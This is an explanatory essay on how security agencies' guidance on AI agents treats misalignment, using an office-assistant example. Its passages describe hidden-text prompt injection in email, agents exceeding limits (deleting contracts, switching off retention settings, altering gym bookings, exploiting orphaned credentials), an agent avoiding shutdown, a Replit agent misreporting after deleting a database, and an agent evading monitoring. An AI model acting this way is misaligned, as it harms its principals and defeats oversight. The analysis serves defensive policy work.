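# AI agent security standards and the problem of misaligned agents

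## AI agents, misalignment and the agencies that write security guidance

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and uses tools to act outside itself, for example by opening a file, sending a message or changing a record. A chatbot, by contrast, answers with text. In 2025 and 2026, government security agencies and standards bodies began to publish advice for organisations that build or use agents. Most of it deals with outsiders who take control of an agent, and with organisations that give an agent more access than it needs. Some of it also deals with agents that act against the people they work for even though nobody has attacked them. AI safety researchers call this problem misalignment, and have mostly studied it separately from the security profession.

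### An assistant with access to email, calendar and files

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. The notice covers only agents that can cause persistent changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

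Suppose a company connects an office assistant of this kind to its staff's email, calendars and shared files. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The scaffolding passes the request to the model with a description of the tools it may use (search the inbox, open a message, move or delete a file, send a reply). The model writes a call to one of these tools, and the software executes it and returns the result. The model then works out the next call from everything it has received so far, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Nobody at the company specified the order of the steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six agencies from five countries, distinguishes agents from earlier language-model systems on this basis, describing agents as systems that pursue underspecified objectives, make long-term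 plans and are intended by their designers to run without continuous human intervention.

A principal is a person or organisation that authorises an agent to act on their behalf. The assistant's principals are the employee who types the request and the company that installed the assistant and set its rules. They can want different things. If an employee wants to delete messages that the company has to keep, the company's rules would normally come first. People who email the employee are not principals, though their words also reach the model.

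A model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its principals did not intend and would reject. An assistant can pursue exactly the goal it was given and still be misaligned if it uses a method its principals would have forbidden. The term does not imply that the model is malicious or conscious.

Computer security traditionally protects three properties of information and systems: confidentiality (only people entitled to information can read it), integrity (nobody alters or destroys it improperly) and availability (people can get at it when they need it). If the assistant forwards the company's contracts to a competitor, it breaches confidentiality, and if it deletes them, it compromises both integrity and availability. These definitions don't require a culprit or a motive, so a misaligned agent can, at least in principle, do harm that a security officer would recognise.

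Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read messages but not delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of organisations that break the rule. One lets a calendar bot see all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's, and the other lets an email assistant write to any inbox. Tight permissions limit the damage whatever its cause, but they can't remove access that the task requires. An assistant whose job includes tidying the mailbox, for example, must be able to delete messages.

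### Three ways to lose the same records

One evening the company finds that its folder of signed contracts is gone. The assistant's log shows the delete command, which could have had quite different causes.

An outsider may have caused the deletion. Suppose a message in the inbox, apparently from a supplier, contained a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to delete the contracts folder. When the assistant opened the message to prepare the employee's usual summary, the hidden line entered the same stream of text as the employee's request. Language models cannot reliably tell the two apart, so the model may treat the hidden line as part of its instructions. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places hostile instructions in a web page, email, document or tool output that the agent will read. It is the usual method of hijacking, which means making an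 agent follow an outsider's instructions. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* describes hijacking in much the same terms and reports that the US government's AI testing centre has already run an initial evaluation of it. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker doesn't need a password in either case, because the agent already has access.

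The attacker can also be a user. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. The supplier's email and the insider's request both lead to an attacker-induced action, which is a harmful action that an agent takes because an outsider or malicious user steered it. Attackers can also use slower methods, such as poisoning the data a model learns from or giving the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers. An uncompromised model is one that has not been attacked, poisoned or given a backdoor.

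An uncompromised model can also delete the contracts by misreading an instruction. The employee might write, "Clear out the old contract stuff before the auditors come," meaning superseded drafts. If the assistant took "old" to refer to the date, as a new colleague might, it would delete everything signed before the current year. The agencies call misinterpretation of human intent a common risk and attribute it to ambiguous or poorly defined tasks. A clearer instruction or a clarifying question from the assistant would prevent this deletion.

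Another possibility is that the request was clear but the assistant chose a harmful method. The employee asked it to bring the shared drive below its storage limit. Instead of compressing or archiving hundreds of files one by one, the assistant deleted the contracts folder because it was the largest item on the drive, then truthfully reported that the drive was within its limit. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. The deletion is also a model-initiated action, a harmful action that an agent takes without any attacker, through its own choice of aim or means. The case would be starker if the company's retention setting had blocked the deletion and the assistant had switched the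 setting off. It would then be hard to blame the wording of the request, because the assistant would have worked around an explicit restriction.

There is no sharp line between a poor request and a bad shortcut. An employee who asks an agent to free up space hasn't told it to keep the contracts, so almost any shortcut could be described as a gap in the instructions. But nobody can list in advance everything they would object to, and an agent that respects only explicit limits is not very useful.

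On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about an incident that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. The account mentions no attacker, and the customer who lost a place was not the assistant's principal. The Directorate presented the case as an example of goal misalignment and specification gaming. It listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make such behaviour more likely, but a short notice based on a press report cannot establish which of them contributed in this case.

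### The disputed case

The contracts are lost in every case. Hijacking is clearly a matter for the people who write security guidance, while badly worded requests look more like a matter for staff training and product design. Deletion initiated by the model is the disputed case, and the central question is whether security guidance covers it and, if so, in more than a passing phrase.

There are reasons to expect security guidance to leave out misalignment. Security work has usually started from an adversary, and many of its measures, such as filtering hostile text or checking who sent a message, do not stop a model from picking a bad method unprompted. The argument for including misalignment is that confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties of the records, and can be lost regardless of who or what does the damage.

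The American request of January 2026 and the joint guidance of May 2026 both name specification gaming as a risk. A later American document focuses on agents that misbehave without being attacked. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST and two other agencies published ten practices on 16 October 2026 for incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. The definition treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so it would not cover a hijacked assistant. However, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, and a company with an AI office assistant is only marginally part of their audience.

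NIST has not yet decided where such cases belong in its general manual on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Under that plan, Part A would cover the hijacked assistant, and Part B, if NIST writes it, would cover the assistant that deleted the contracts to save space.

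### Who writes the guidance, and with what powers

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, standards and guidelines but does not regulate companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main point of contact with the AI industry. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for capabilities that could threaten national security, and helps industry develop voluntary standards, but it cannot order a company to fix an agent. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but its agent guidance is only advice to private firms. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, also protects the government's national security systems and advises everyone else.

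In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The journalist Raywood describes it as the national technical authority for cyber security, including AI. It gives technical advice and is not a regulator. The AI Security Institute, a research body within the Cabinet Office, aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also develops and tests mitigations.

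The British and American institutes both had "Safety" in their names until 2025. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the British institute's change to "Security" on 14 February. He told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a plan under which the American institute became CAISI and was instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

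Kyle's examples are all of people misusing AI, and misalignment is on neither list. But the British government also cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks may come "from the models themselves", in a ministerial statement of 24 February reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

The American centre, CAISI, has since changed its name again. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that an executive order of late September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, and for now gives the new term the statutory meaning of AI. The centre's web page therefore now calls it NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and lists essentially the same tasks.

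The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. It supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can demand information from them, evaluate their models and fine them. Those powers apply to the developer of the model inside the office assistant but not to a company that only uses the assistant, which may have separate duties under other parts of the Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives technical advice and prepares certification schemes but has no comparable power to punish. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency can impose binding requirements on the owners of critical information infrastructure under the country's Cybersecurity Act, but its AI guidelines are voluntary.

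### Guidance, standards, catalogues and laws

Texts from these bodies differ in how binding they are. Guidance is advice, such as the six agencies' recommendations that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access and that they use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that connects its assistant to the contracts folder anyway does not break a rule by ignoring that advice. A standard is an agreed specification for checking a product or an organisation, and it is usually voluntary until a contract or a law requires it.

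A control catalogue lists protective measures from which an organisation selects what it needs. NIST's SP 800-53 is the best-known example and includes least privilege. Federal agencies have to draw on it, and private companies may choose to. NIST also writes profiles, which adapt an existing framework to a particular subject. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes one that gives each outcome in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework a priority from 1 to 3 for AI. A law, such as the AI Act, imposes duties that an authority or a court can enforce.

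The January 2026 request is only a set of questions for the public, so it is none of these. The centre said in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that the answers would inform future voluntary guidelines and its own research.

Voluntary guidance can still acquire some force. In the National Law Review, the lawyer Frances Green expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and their definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) similarly tells organisations to expect more compliance demands and to build defensible records of how they reduced risk. These predictions are plausible, but they come from lawyers who advise on compliance and are not evidence that any court or insurer has yet applied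 the guidance in this way.

The main American, Australian and jointly issued documents that bear on agents are, by date:

- September 2020: NIST's SP 800-53, Revision 5, a catalogue of security and privacy controls.
- 2025: NIST's AI 100-2e2025, a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and of mitigations.
- 16 December 2025: NIST's preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596).
- 8 January 2026: CAISI's request for information on the security of AI agents, with comments due by 9 March.
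- 1 May 2026: *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.
- 11 August 2026: the Australian Signals Directorate's notice on the gym-booking incident.
- 16 October 2026: ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA for incidents in the training and evaluation of agents.
- November 2026: NIST's IR 8621, a workshop report with plans for revising its incident-response guidance.

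## Whether an unattacked agent is a security risk: the US request of January 2026

CAISI's request for information lists the novel security risks of AI agents, including one that involves no attacker. That risk bears directly on the case of the assistant that deleted the contracts to save space. Because the answers were to inform CAISI's guidelines, the request was an early indication of what those guidelines might cover.

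### Three classes of novel risk

In the notice, NIST sets aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication (checking who someone is) or memory handling. It then describes three classes of risk that arise because an agent contains a machine-learning model.

One class is adversarial attacks on the model. It includes data poisoning during training and indirect prompt injection during use, such as the hidden line in the supplier's email. Another class is models with deliberately placed backdoors. It overlaps with the first, since poisoning can create a backdoor, but it also includes models whose own developers built one in. The remaining class is the risk that the behaviour of "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity". NIST's examples are models that exhibit specification gaming or "otherwise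 pursue misaligned objectives".

Four days later, in its announcement of the request, NIST described this last risk as models taking actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". This wording resolves a small ambiguity in the original notice, whose readers could have called a hijacked assistant's model uncompromised because nobody had altered it. Under the new wording, hijacking clearly counts as an attack, because hostile text in an email is an adversarial input.

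CAISI asked for no comments on certain subjects, including the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The request therefore covers an agent that breaks into a system unprompted because this helps it finish a task, but not a criminal who directs an agent to break into a bank. The ministerial statements of 2025 had emphasized people misusing AI, but CAISI probably made this exclusion because NIST was already covering misuse in separate draft guidelines for AI developers, which the notice cites.

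### A test with two conditions

The sentence on uncompromised models in effect sets two conditions: nobody has compromised the model, and its behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. A threat is enough, so the harm need not have happened yet. Specification gaming and misaligned objectives follow an "e.g.", so other causes can also qualify. The assistant that misread "old contract stuff" and deleted signed contracts would meet both conditions without being misaligned.

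In the six agencies' example, an agent disables security updates because they would interrupt the server it has to keep running. Nobody has attacked the agent. Its change leaves known flaws open to anyone who can reach the server, which threatens confidentiality, integrity and even availability, which the change was meant to protect. An outsider may later exploit one of those flaws but played no part in the agent's decision, so the example shows that an unattacked agent can be a security risk.

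An agent that leaks a file without being attacked is also a security risk. Suppose the office assistant cannot open a contract in an old format, so it uploads the file to a free conversion website that makes its uploads public. The employee gets the summary she asked for, but strangers can now read the contract. The company has lost confidentiality, whatever the assistant's reason for uploading the file.

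It is harder to judge a case in which the assistant infers a salary from files that it is allowed to open. Suppose it may read the department's monthly pay totals and the list of staff with their starting dates. The total rises from £40,000 to £44,500 in a month when one person joined and nothing else changed, so the newcomer earns £4,500 a month. The assistant puts this figure in a budget summary for a colleague. If the colleague could open both files too, the company had in effect already disclosed the salary. If not, the assistant has given the colleague information that they weren't entitled to, which is a breach of confidentiality in the ordinary sense. NIST treats the matter as unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and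 whether the user has the right to see the combined answer.

In both the server and salary cases, the permission system may have allowed every step the agent took. A company that considers anything the software permits to be proper will find nothing wrong with either. The test catches them only if the company judges what is proper by what its principals would accept. That standard is less convenient because logs don't record what principals would accept.

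Slanted advice fails the test. For example, an employee might ask which of two suppliers to keep, and the assistant might recommend one without mentioning its record of late deliveries. Nobody has read anything they shouldn't have, and no record has changed or become unavailable. Integrity traditionally concerns improper changes to existing information and systems, though one could stretch it to include the truthfulness of what a system tells its users. The result would be different if the assistant overwrote the company's delivery records with its slanted account, or if it advised turning off the security updates. The test sorts cases by the kind of harm, not by how serious it is, and bad advice about a supplier might well cost the company more than the leaked contract.

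It can also be hard to establish that a model is uncompromised. Backdoors are meant to stay hidden, and a company that rents its model from a developer usually cannot inspect the training data. After an incident, it may never find out whether an attacker was involved. This makes no difference for the January request, because CAISI asked about both compromised and uncompromised models. But if a later document covered only attacks and backdoors, an organisation would have to find an attacker before it knew whether the guidance applied.

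### How firm the inclusion is

Misalignment does not seem to have been a priority for CAISI. The sentence on uncompromised models is in the notice's background section. The summary at the top lists only "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", and an exploit normally needs an attacker. None of the 24 lettered questions CAISI asks the public mentions misalignment, specification gaming or a model's objectives, and the only specific attack they mention is prompt injection.

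The defences in the notice also tend to address hijacking. Besides established practices such as least privilege, CAISI lists instruction hierarchy, in which developers train a model to prioritise its principals' instructions over text from other sources. This helps against the hidden line in the supplier's email, but does little about an assistant that has only the employee's instruction and chooses a bad way to carry it out. The CAISI research that the notice cites is about hijacking too.

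Still, the sentence matters because it defines the subject of the request. NIST writes that the request focuses on novel risks and then states which risks belong to that category. The questions repeatedly use the phrase "security threats, risks, or vulnerabilities" without defining it, so a respondent has to go back to the background to find out what it covers. An account of specification gaming would have answered question 1(a), on the threats unique to agents, as CAISI put it. NIST also included the point in its announcement, which is only a few paragraphs long.

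Several questions apply whatever the cause of the harm. In question 4(b), CAISI asks about the practical use of "undoes, rollbacks, or negations for unwanted actions". A company that wants its contracts folder back needs the same undo function whether the agent deleted it because of a hidden instruction or a storage limit. The questions on constraining an agent's environment and on monitoring it also apply in both cases, as does the suggestion that people approve consequential actions. CAISI put all of these among the nine questions that respondents with little time should answer first. But a respondent could answer all nine thoroughly while considering only hackers.

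As the legal basis for its request, NIST cites a law that covers research and best practices for AI systems, including "their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks". Because the law lists safety as well as robustness, asking about models that nobody has attacked is within NIST's powers, though this does not show what the agency plans to do.

The passage on uncompromised models is more surprising given the political setting. MeriTalk presented the request as part of a push by the Trump administration to move NIST from evaluating existential risks towards security practices and measurement. The same report quoted the passage as one of CAISI's interests, so at least one outside reader took it seriously. Neither the notice nor the announcement shows how the passage got there, so it is unclear whether it was an alignment concern that survived by being put in security terms.

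On balance, CAISI did treat misalignment as a security risk, but it gave respondents little encouragement to write about it.

### What NIST did next

On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched a programme on standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry to develop standards and the United States to lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols through which agents communicate, and researching agent security and identity. NIST justifies the programme by arguing that companies will hold back from adopting agents unless they are confident that agents are reliable and work with other systems. According to the programme's page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the research includes security evaluations that would help consumers to compare products,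 and ways to authenticate agents.

Neither text mentions uncompromised models or misaligned objectives. The subject would fit, since an assistant that deletes the wrong folder is plainly unreliable, but NIST does not develop it. Launch announcements rarely go into types of risk, and NIST named the January request as one of the ways to influence the programme. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among the replies that agents present novel security threats.

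NIST's control overlays could matter more in practice, because they build on SP 800-53, the catalogue that federal agencies must use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance made by tailoring a general baseline. NIST plans one volume covering both single agents and systems of several agents that work together. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* briefly describes what such systems can do, such as plan, adapt and coordinate with limited human supervision, but leaves out what can go wrong.

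NIST (2026) explained the method in an annotated outline for a workshop in January. The agency starts from its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and matches the attacks and their mitigations to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have if it follows NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, and tailors the selected controls to the use case. In the proposed format, each control's entry includes the relevant attack's ID number.

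An overlay that NIST built this way would have no obvious place for specification gaming, because specification gaming is not an attack. The project's stated aim, to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, is broader than this method and would include it. The method may change, because the outline works through only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants, and NIST asked for comments on gaps and on controls missing from SP 800-53.

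Many of the controls would also restrain an unattacked agent. The outline's candidates include least privilege, event logging, process isolation and fail-safe procedures, none of which depends on finding an attacker. But organisations will apply them partly according to NIST's explanations. The draft text on least privilege includes models among the things that should have minimal access rights, but it gives the purpose as ensuring that the model is available only to "authorized and appropriate individuals". That purpose is to protect the model from people, and it omits a company's need to protect its files from an office assistant.

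NIST has not yet published the volume that would settle this. It first hoped to issue a public draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By January 2026 it had moved the first drafts to between April and June, placed agents last in the series and planned to finish everything in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST renamed the project's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026 under the executive order on terminology. The page still lists both agent use cases as proposals and has no draft for either.

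The paper on agent identity comes from another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which demonstrates security practices with commercially available products. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should identify an agent, verify its identity, decide what it may do and record what it did. They describe their questions as complementary to CAISI's but "distinct from" them. They devote a set of questions to prompt injection but do not mention misaligned objectives.

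Better identity checks would not have saved the contracts, because the company's own assistant deleted them while working for a genuine employee, and it had permission to delete files. Identity standards would have helped afterwards by giving the company a trustworthy record of who acted on whose authority. Two of the questions do come close to addressing the problem. One is how to apply least privilege to an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The other is how to make agents log their "actions and intent" in a form that nobody can tamper with. A log of intent might have shown that the assistant chose the contracts folder for its size. But a tamper-proof log only guarantees that nobody has altered the entry since it was written, not that the recorded reason actually led to the deletion.

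Fisher and Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, went much further in a later NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*. They warn that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets or codebases while trying different routes to a goal. They add that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit vulnerabilities or use "orphaned credentials", meaning login details that nobody manages any more, to gain extra privileges. They attribute this to the agent's "opportunistic nature". Both cases threaten the traditional security properties without an attacker, so both would meet the January test, although Fisher and Galluzzo never use the word misalignment. The warning about limited access is also stronger than anything in the request, because it implies that tight permissions may not stop the agent itself. However, they describe no incident to support it, and a blog post has less standing than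 a guideline.

It is unclear how much of this will reach the finished guidance. NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk scheduled for 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses and lists "unpredictable autonomous behavior" among the risks that identity standards have to manage. That phrase is broad enough to cover misalignment, honest mistakes and much else.

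The ten practices of October 2026 most clearly retain the idea that an agent can be harmful without being attacked, because their definition of uninstructed actions excludes hijacking. However, the agencies judge harm by the operator's limits, whereas CAISI judged it by confidentiality, integrity and availability. An assistant that switched off the company's retention setting would meet the agencies' definition more easily than one that deleted a folder nobody had told it to keep.

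## The model itself as a threat source

A company that assesses the risks to its files has to record where harm could come from. If an outsider hijacks the company's AI assistant, the threat source is the outsider, but if the assistant deletes contracts to save space, the main candidate is the model itself. NIST's standard categories of threat source have no obvious place for the model.

### Four categories and a poor fit

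A threat source is a person, thing or condition that may cause harm, such as a burglar, a careless clerk or a flood. Of these, only the burglar is a threat actor, meaning a source that intends harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a source do damage, such as an unlocked door. Safety engineers call a condition that can lead to harm without anyone intending it, such as a wet floor, a hazard.

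A model can be the vulnerability in one incident and the threat source in another. When a hidden line in an email hijacks the assistant, the sender is the threat actor, and the model's inability to separate instructions from other text is the vulnerability. When the assistant deletes the contracts on its own initiative, the model is the threat source, and its broad delete permission is the vulnerability. One could also call the model's tendency to take shortcuts a hazard, since nobody intended it, although an agent, unlike a hazard such as a wet floor, may get around the barriers people set up.

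SP 800-30, NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment, divides threat sources into adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline of the guide by the internet domain name coordinator ICANN, describes adversarial sources as individuals, groups, organisations or states that "seek to exploit the organization's dependence on cyber resources". According to The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, accidental sources are users who make errors, structural sources are failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, and environmental sources are natural disasters and infrastructure outages.

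The assistant is not a person, group or state, and none is directing it against the company. According to The Art of Service, assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. The assistant has the capability to delete the folder and picked a target, the largest item on the drive, but it had no intent to harm the company. Software can still count as adversarial, since a draft of NIST's *An Introduction to Information Security* groups malicious code with hackers and foreign spies. But a virus carries out its author's hostile plan, and nobody built the assistant to destroy contracts.

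The accidental type fits some of the assistant's failures. Rolling Thunder Security, in a guide to SP 800-30, describes this type as unintentional actions by authorised users and gives accidental deletion of data as an example. An assistant with its own account and permissions is in effect an authorised user, so its misreading of "old contract stuff" would count. Deleting the folder to meet the storage limit is different, because the assistant chose the folder, deleted it and achieved its aim.

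The software also did not fail in the ordinary sense. An ordinary software failure can be just as destructive. According to *Rogue agents*, by the security company Snyk, a deployment error in 2012 left one server at the trading firm Knight Capital running code from 2003, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes through trades that were all technically authorised. That failure belongs under structural sources, because the old code would not have looked for another way to place the trades if something had blocked them.

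An agent sometimes looks for another way, as the assistant in the Australian gym case did. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls that case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack and traces it to an innocuous request for a place in a sold-out class. The user had no quarrel with the gym, but for a few minutes the assistant treated the gym's software as an intruder would.

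The remaining type, environmental, covers a rented model that goes offline, but not one that works and chooses badly.

How a company classifies the assistant affects which precautions it takes. Suppose the company locks the contracts folder. The lock will stop a clerk who might have deleted the folder by mistake, so an assessor who has classed the assistant as a source of accidents will probably consider the problem solved. The assistant might also stop, or it might get around the lock by changing the retention setting. The assessor can prepare for this only by asking what other routes the assistant could reach, as they would for a burglar or other adversary. Treating the assistant as a full adversary would also mislead, because the company would look for hostile intent or outside contacts that don't exist.

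Older classifications have the same difficulty. The Software Engineering Institute (2010) at Carnegie Mellon University divided operational cyber risks into the actions of people, failures of technology, failed internal processes and external events. People could act inadvertently or deliberately, or fail to act, while hardware and software could only fail. An agent is technology that also acts, so it does not fit neatly into either category. The scope statement of the May 2026 joint guidance, on the website of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, avoids the choice by listing "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" alongside threats and vulnerabilities.

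A misaligned model is therefore a threat source but not a threat actor, at least in the usual sense of someone who intends harm. SP 800-30 could add a fifth type of threat source for systems that pursue goals. Assessors would rate such a system's capability as they rate an adversary's, without having to find hostile intent.

### What the lists of AI threats cover

Most specialised lists of AI threats also start from an attacker. NIST's AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (2025), underlies the agency's planned control overlays. The taxonomy leaves out failures that arise from a system's design rather than from an attack, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its reply to CAISI.

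NIST's draft AI 800-1 covers misuse risk from powerful models, which it defines as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. A footnote excludes "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". The model does not have to be compromised, but a person has to intend harm. The two documents' limits are reasonable, since one is about attacks and the other about misuse, but neither covers an agent that harms its own principals unprompted.

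MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, has the same starting point. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS and modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. In October 2024 the security company Trend Micro concluded that ATLAS "doesn't address Rogue AI directly". At the time, ATLAS's entries on prompt injection, jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) and model poisoning described ways for an attacker to turn a model against its owner. MITRE has since added techniques that concern agents. Still, ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so a deletion initiated by the model would fit only if MITRE treated the model itself as the adversary.

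OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of common software weaknesses, comes closer. It published a list of threats to agents in February 2025 and updated it in December. The updated list, *Agentic AI* (2025), has 17 threats, most of which it defines by what attackers do. But the seventh, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", arises when agents "develop misaligned strategies without direct malicious input", according to the summary table. OWASP distinguishes this threat from hallucination (a model's confident invention of false information) because it comes from advanced reasoning and not just from random error. This category describes the assistant's shortcut well and doesn't require the agent to have been compromised.

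A few pages later, OWASP describes the same threat differently, as one that occurs "when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities or AI's tendency to bypass constraints". This wording makes the model's tendency a vulnerability that someone else has to exploit. The five scenarios that follow support the first description, since none of them involves an attacker. In one, a trading agent breaks the rules to meet a profit target, and in another, an agent alters its availability targets to avoid being shut down. In a third, a military drone reportedly treated an operator's order to abort as an obstacle. That scenario is poor evidence, because the US Air Force officer who told the story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment.

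The inconsistency probably comes from the threat modelling method. OWASP describes it as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective", and an author working this way will tend to supply an adversary even where the example has none. A security team that reads only the longer entry could reasonably conclude that filtering prompts would deal with the problem. The summary table recommends other measures, including human confirmation of high-risk actions and checks on whether the agent behaves consistently.

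The same community's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of priorities for 2026, ends with an entry called "Rogue Agents". "Rogue" has several meanings in AI safety and security, not all of which involve misalignment. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), sums up the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", without mentioning compromise.

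The project's own explanations also vary on this point. In a January talk, *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) showed a summary slide, still marked as a release candidate, that attributed rogue behaviour to "compromised or malicious agents". A later slide used the words "misaligned or compromised". His example was an agent on Replit, a platform for writing software. Without being attacked, the agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers about what it had done.

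*OWASP ASI10*, a summary of the entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, offers a way to reconcile these versions. An outside attack "can initiate the drift", but it is one possible cause among several, and the entry concerns the loss of reliable behaviour that follows from any of them. Snyk interprets the entry in much the same way. It contrasts the usual security question of who has authority to do something with the question "is this agent still being the thing we authorized?"

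The words "still" and "drift" in that question imply that the agent once behaved properly and then changed, but the contracts assistant may have had the same tendency since the day the company installed it and shown it only when the drive first filled up. A monitoring system that compares an agent with its own past behaviour would have learned to treat that tendency as normal.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, pays less attention to the cause. It counts any consequential action outside an agent's intended scope as a "misaligned agent action", whether it results from bad instructions, prompt injection or errors that build up over many steps. The term therefore covers both an assistant that misbehaves without being attacked and one that has been hijacked. The two OWASP entries are unevenly drafted, but they are more useful for separating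 these cases because they at least name misalignment as a cause.

### The agent as an insider

Sotiropoulos also described rogue agents as insider threats, and the comparison has become common. It is attractive because security departments already have methods for dealing with people who harm an organisation from within.

CISA defines an insider threat as the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. This covers an employee who sends a payroll file to the wrong address, so the assistant's lack of malice does not rule it out. The definition does assume, however, that an insider is a person. SP 800-30 in effect splits insiders between two of its types of threat source, with malicious insiders under adversarial and careless ones under accidental, so treating the assistant as an insider does not make it easier to classify.

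The Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, made the fullest case for comparing misaligned agents to insider threats in its reply to CAISI, *NIST RFI Response*. In it, Mallah (2026) calls an agent that pursues misaligned objectives with legitimate access a "synthetic insider threat". Such an agent's access is authorised, so defences at the edge of the network do not stop it. It does not socialise with colleagues, so they cannot notice it becoming secretive or resentful. It can also collect data, login details and influence through a series of permitted steps, none of which sets off an alarm.

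Mallah's most important claim is that an agent that can find its way around a complicated organisation can use the same skill to work out how the organisation monitors it and stay below the level anyone would notice. He therefore recommends that companies treat a steady build-up of access and knowledge as a warning sign, even if no single action looks wrong. For the office assistant, this would mean asking why it had kept copies of passwords it found while sorting the mail.

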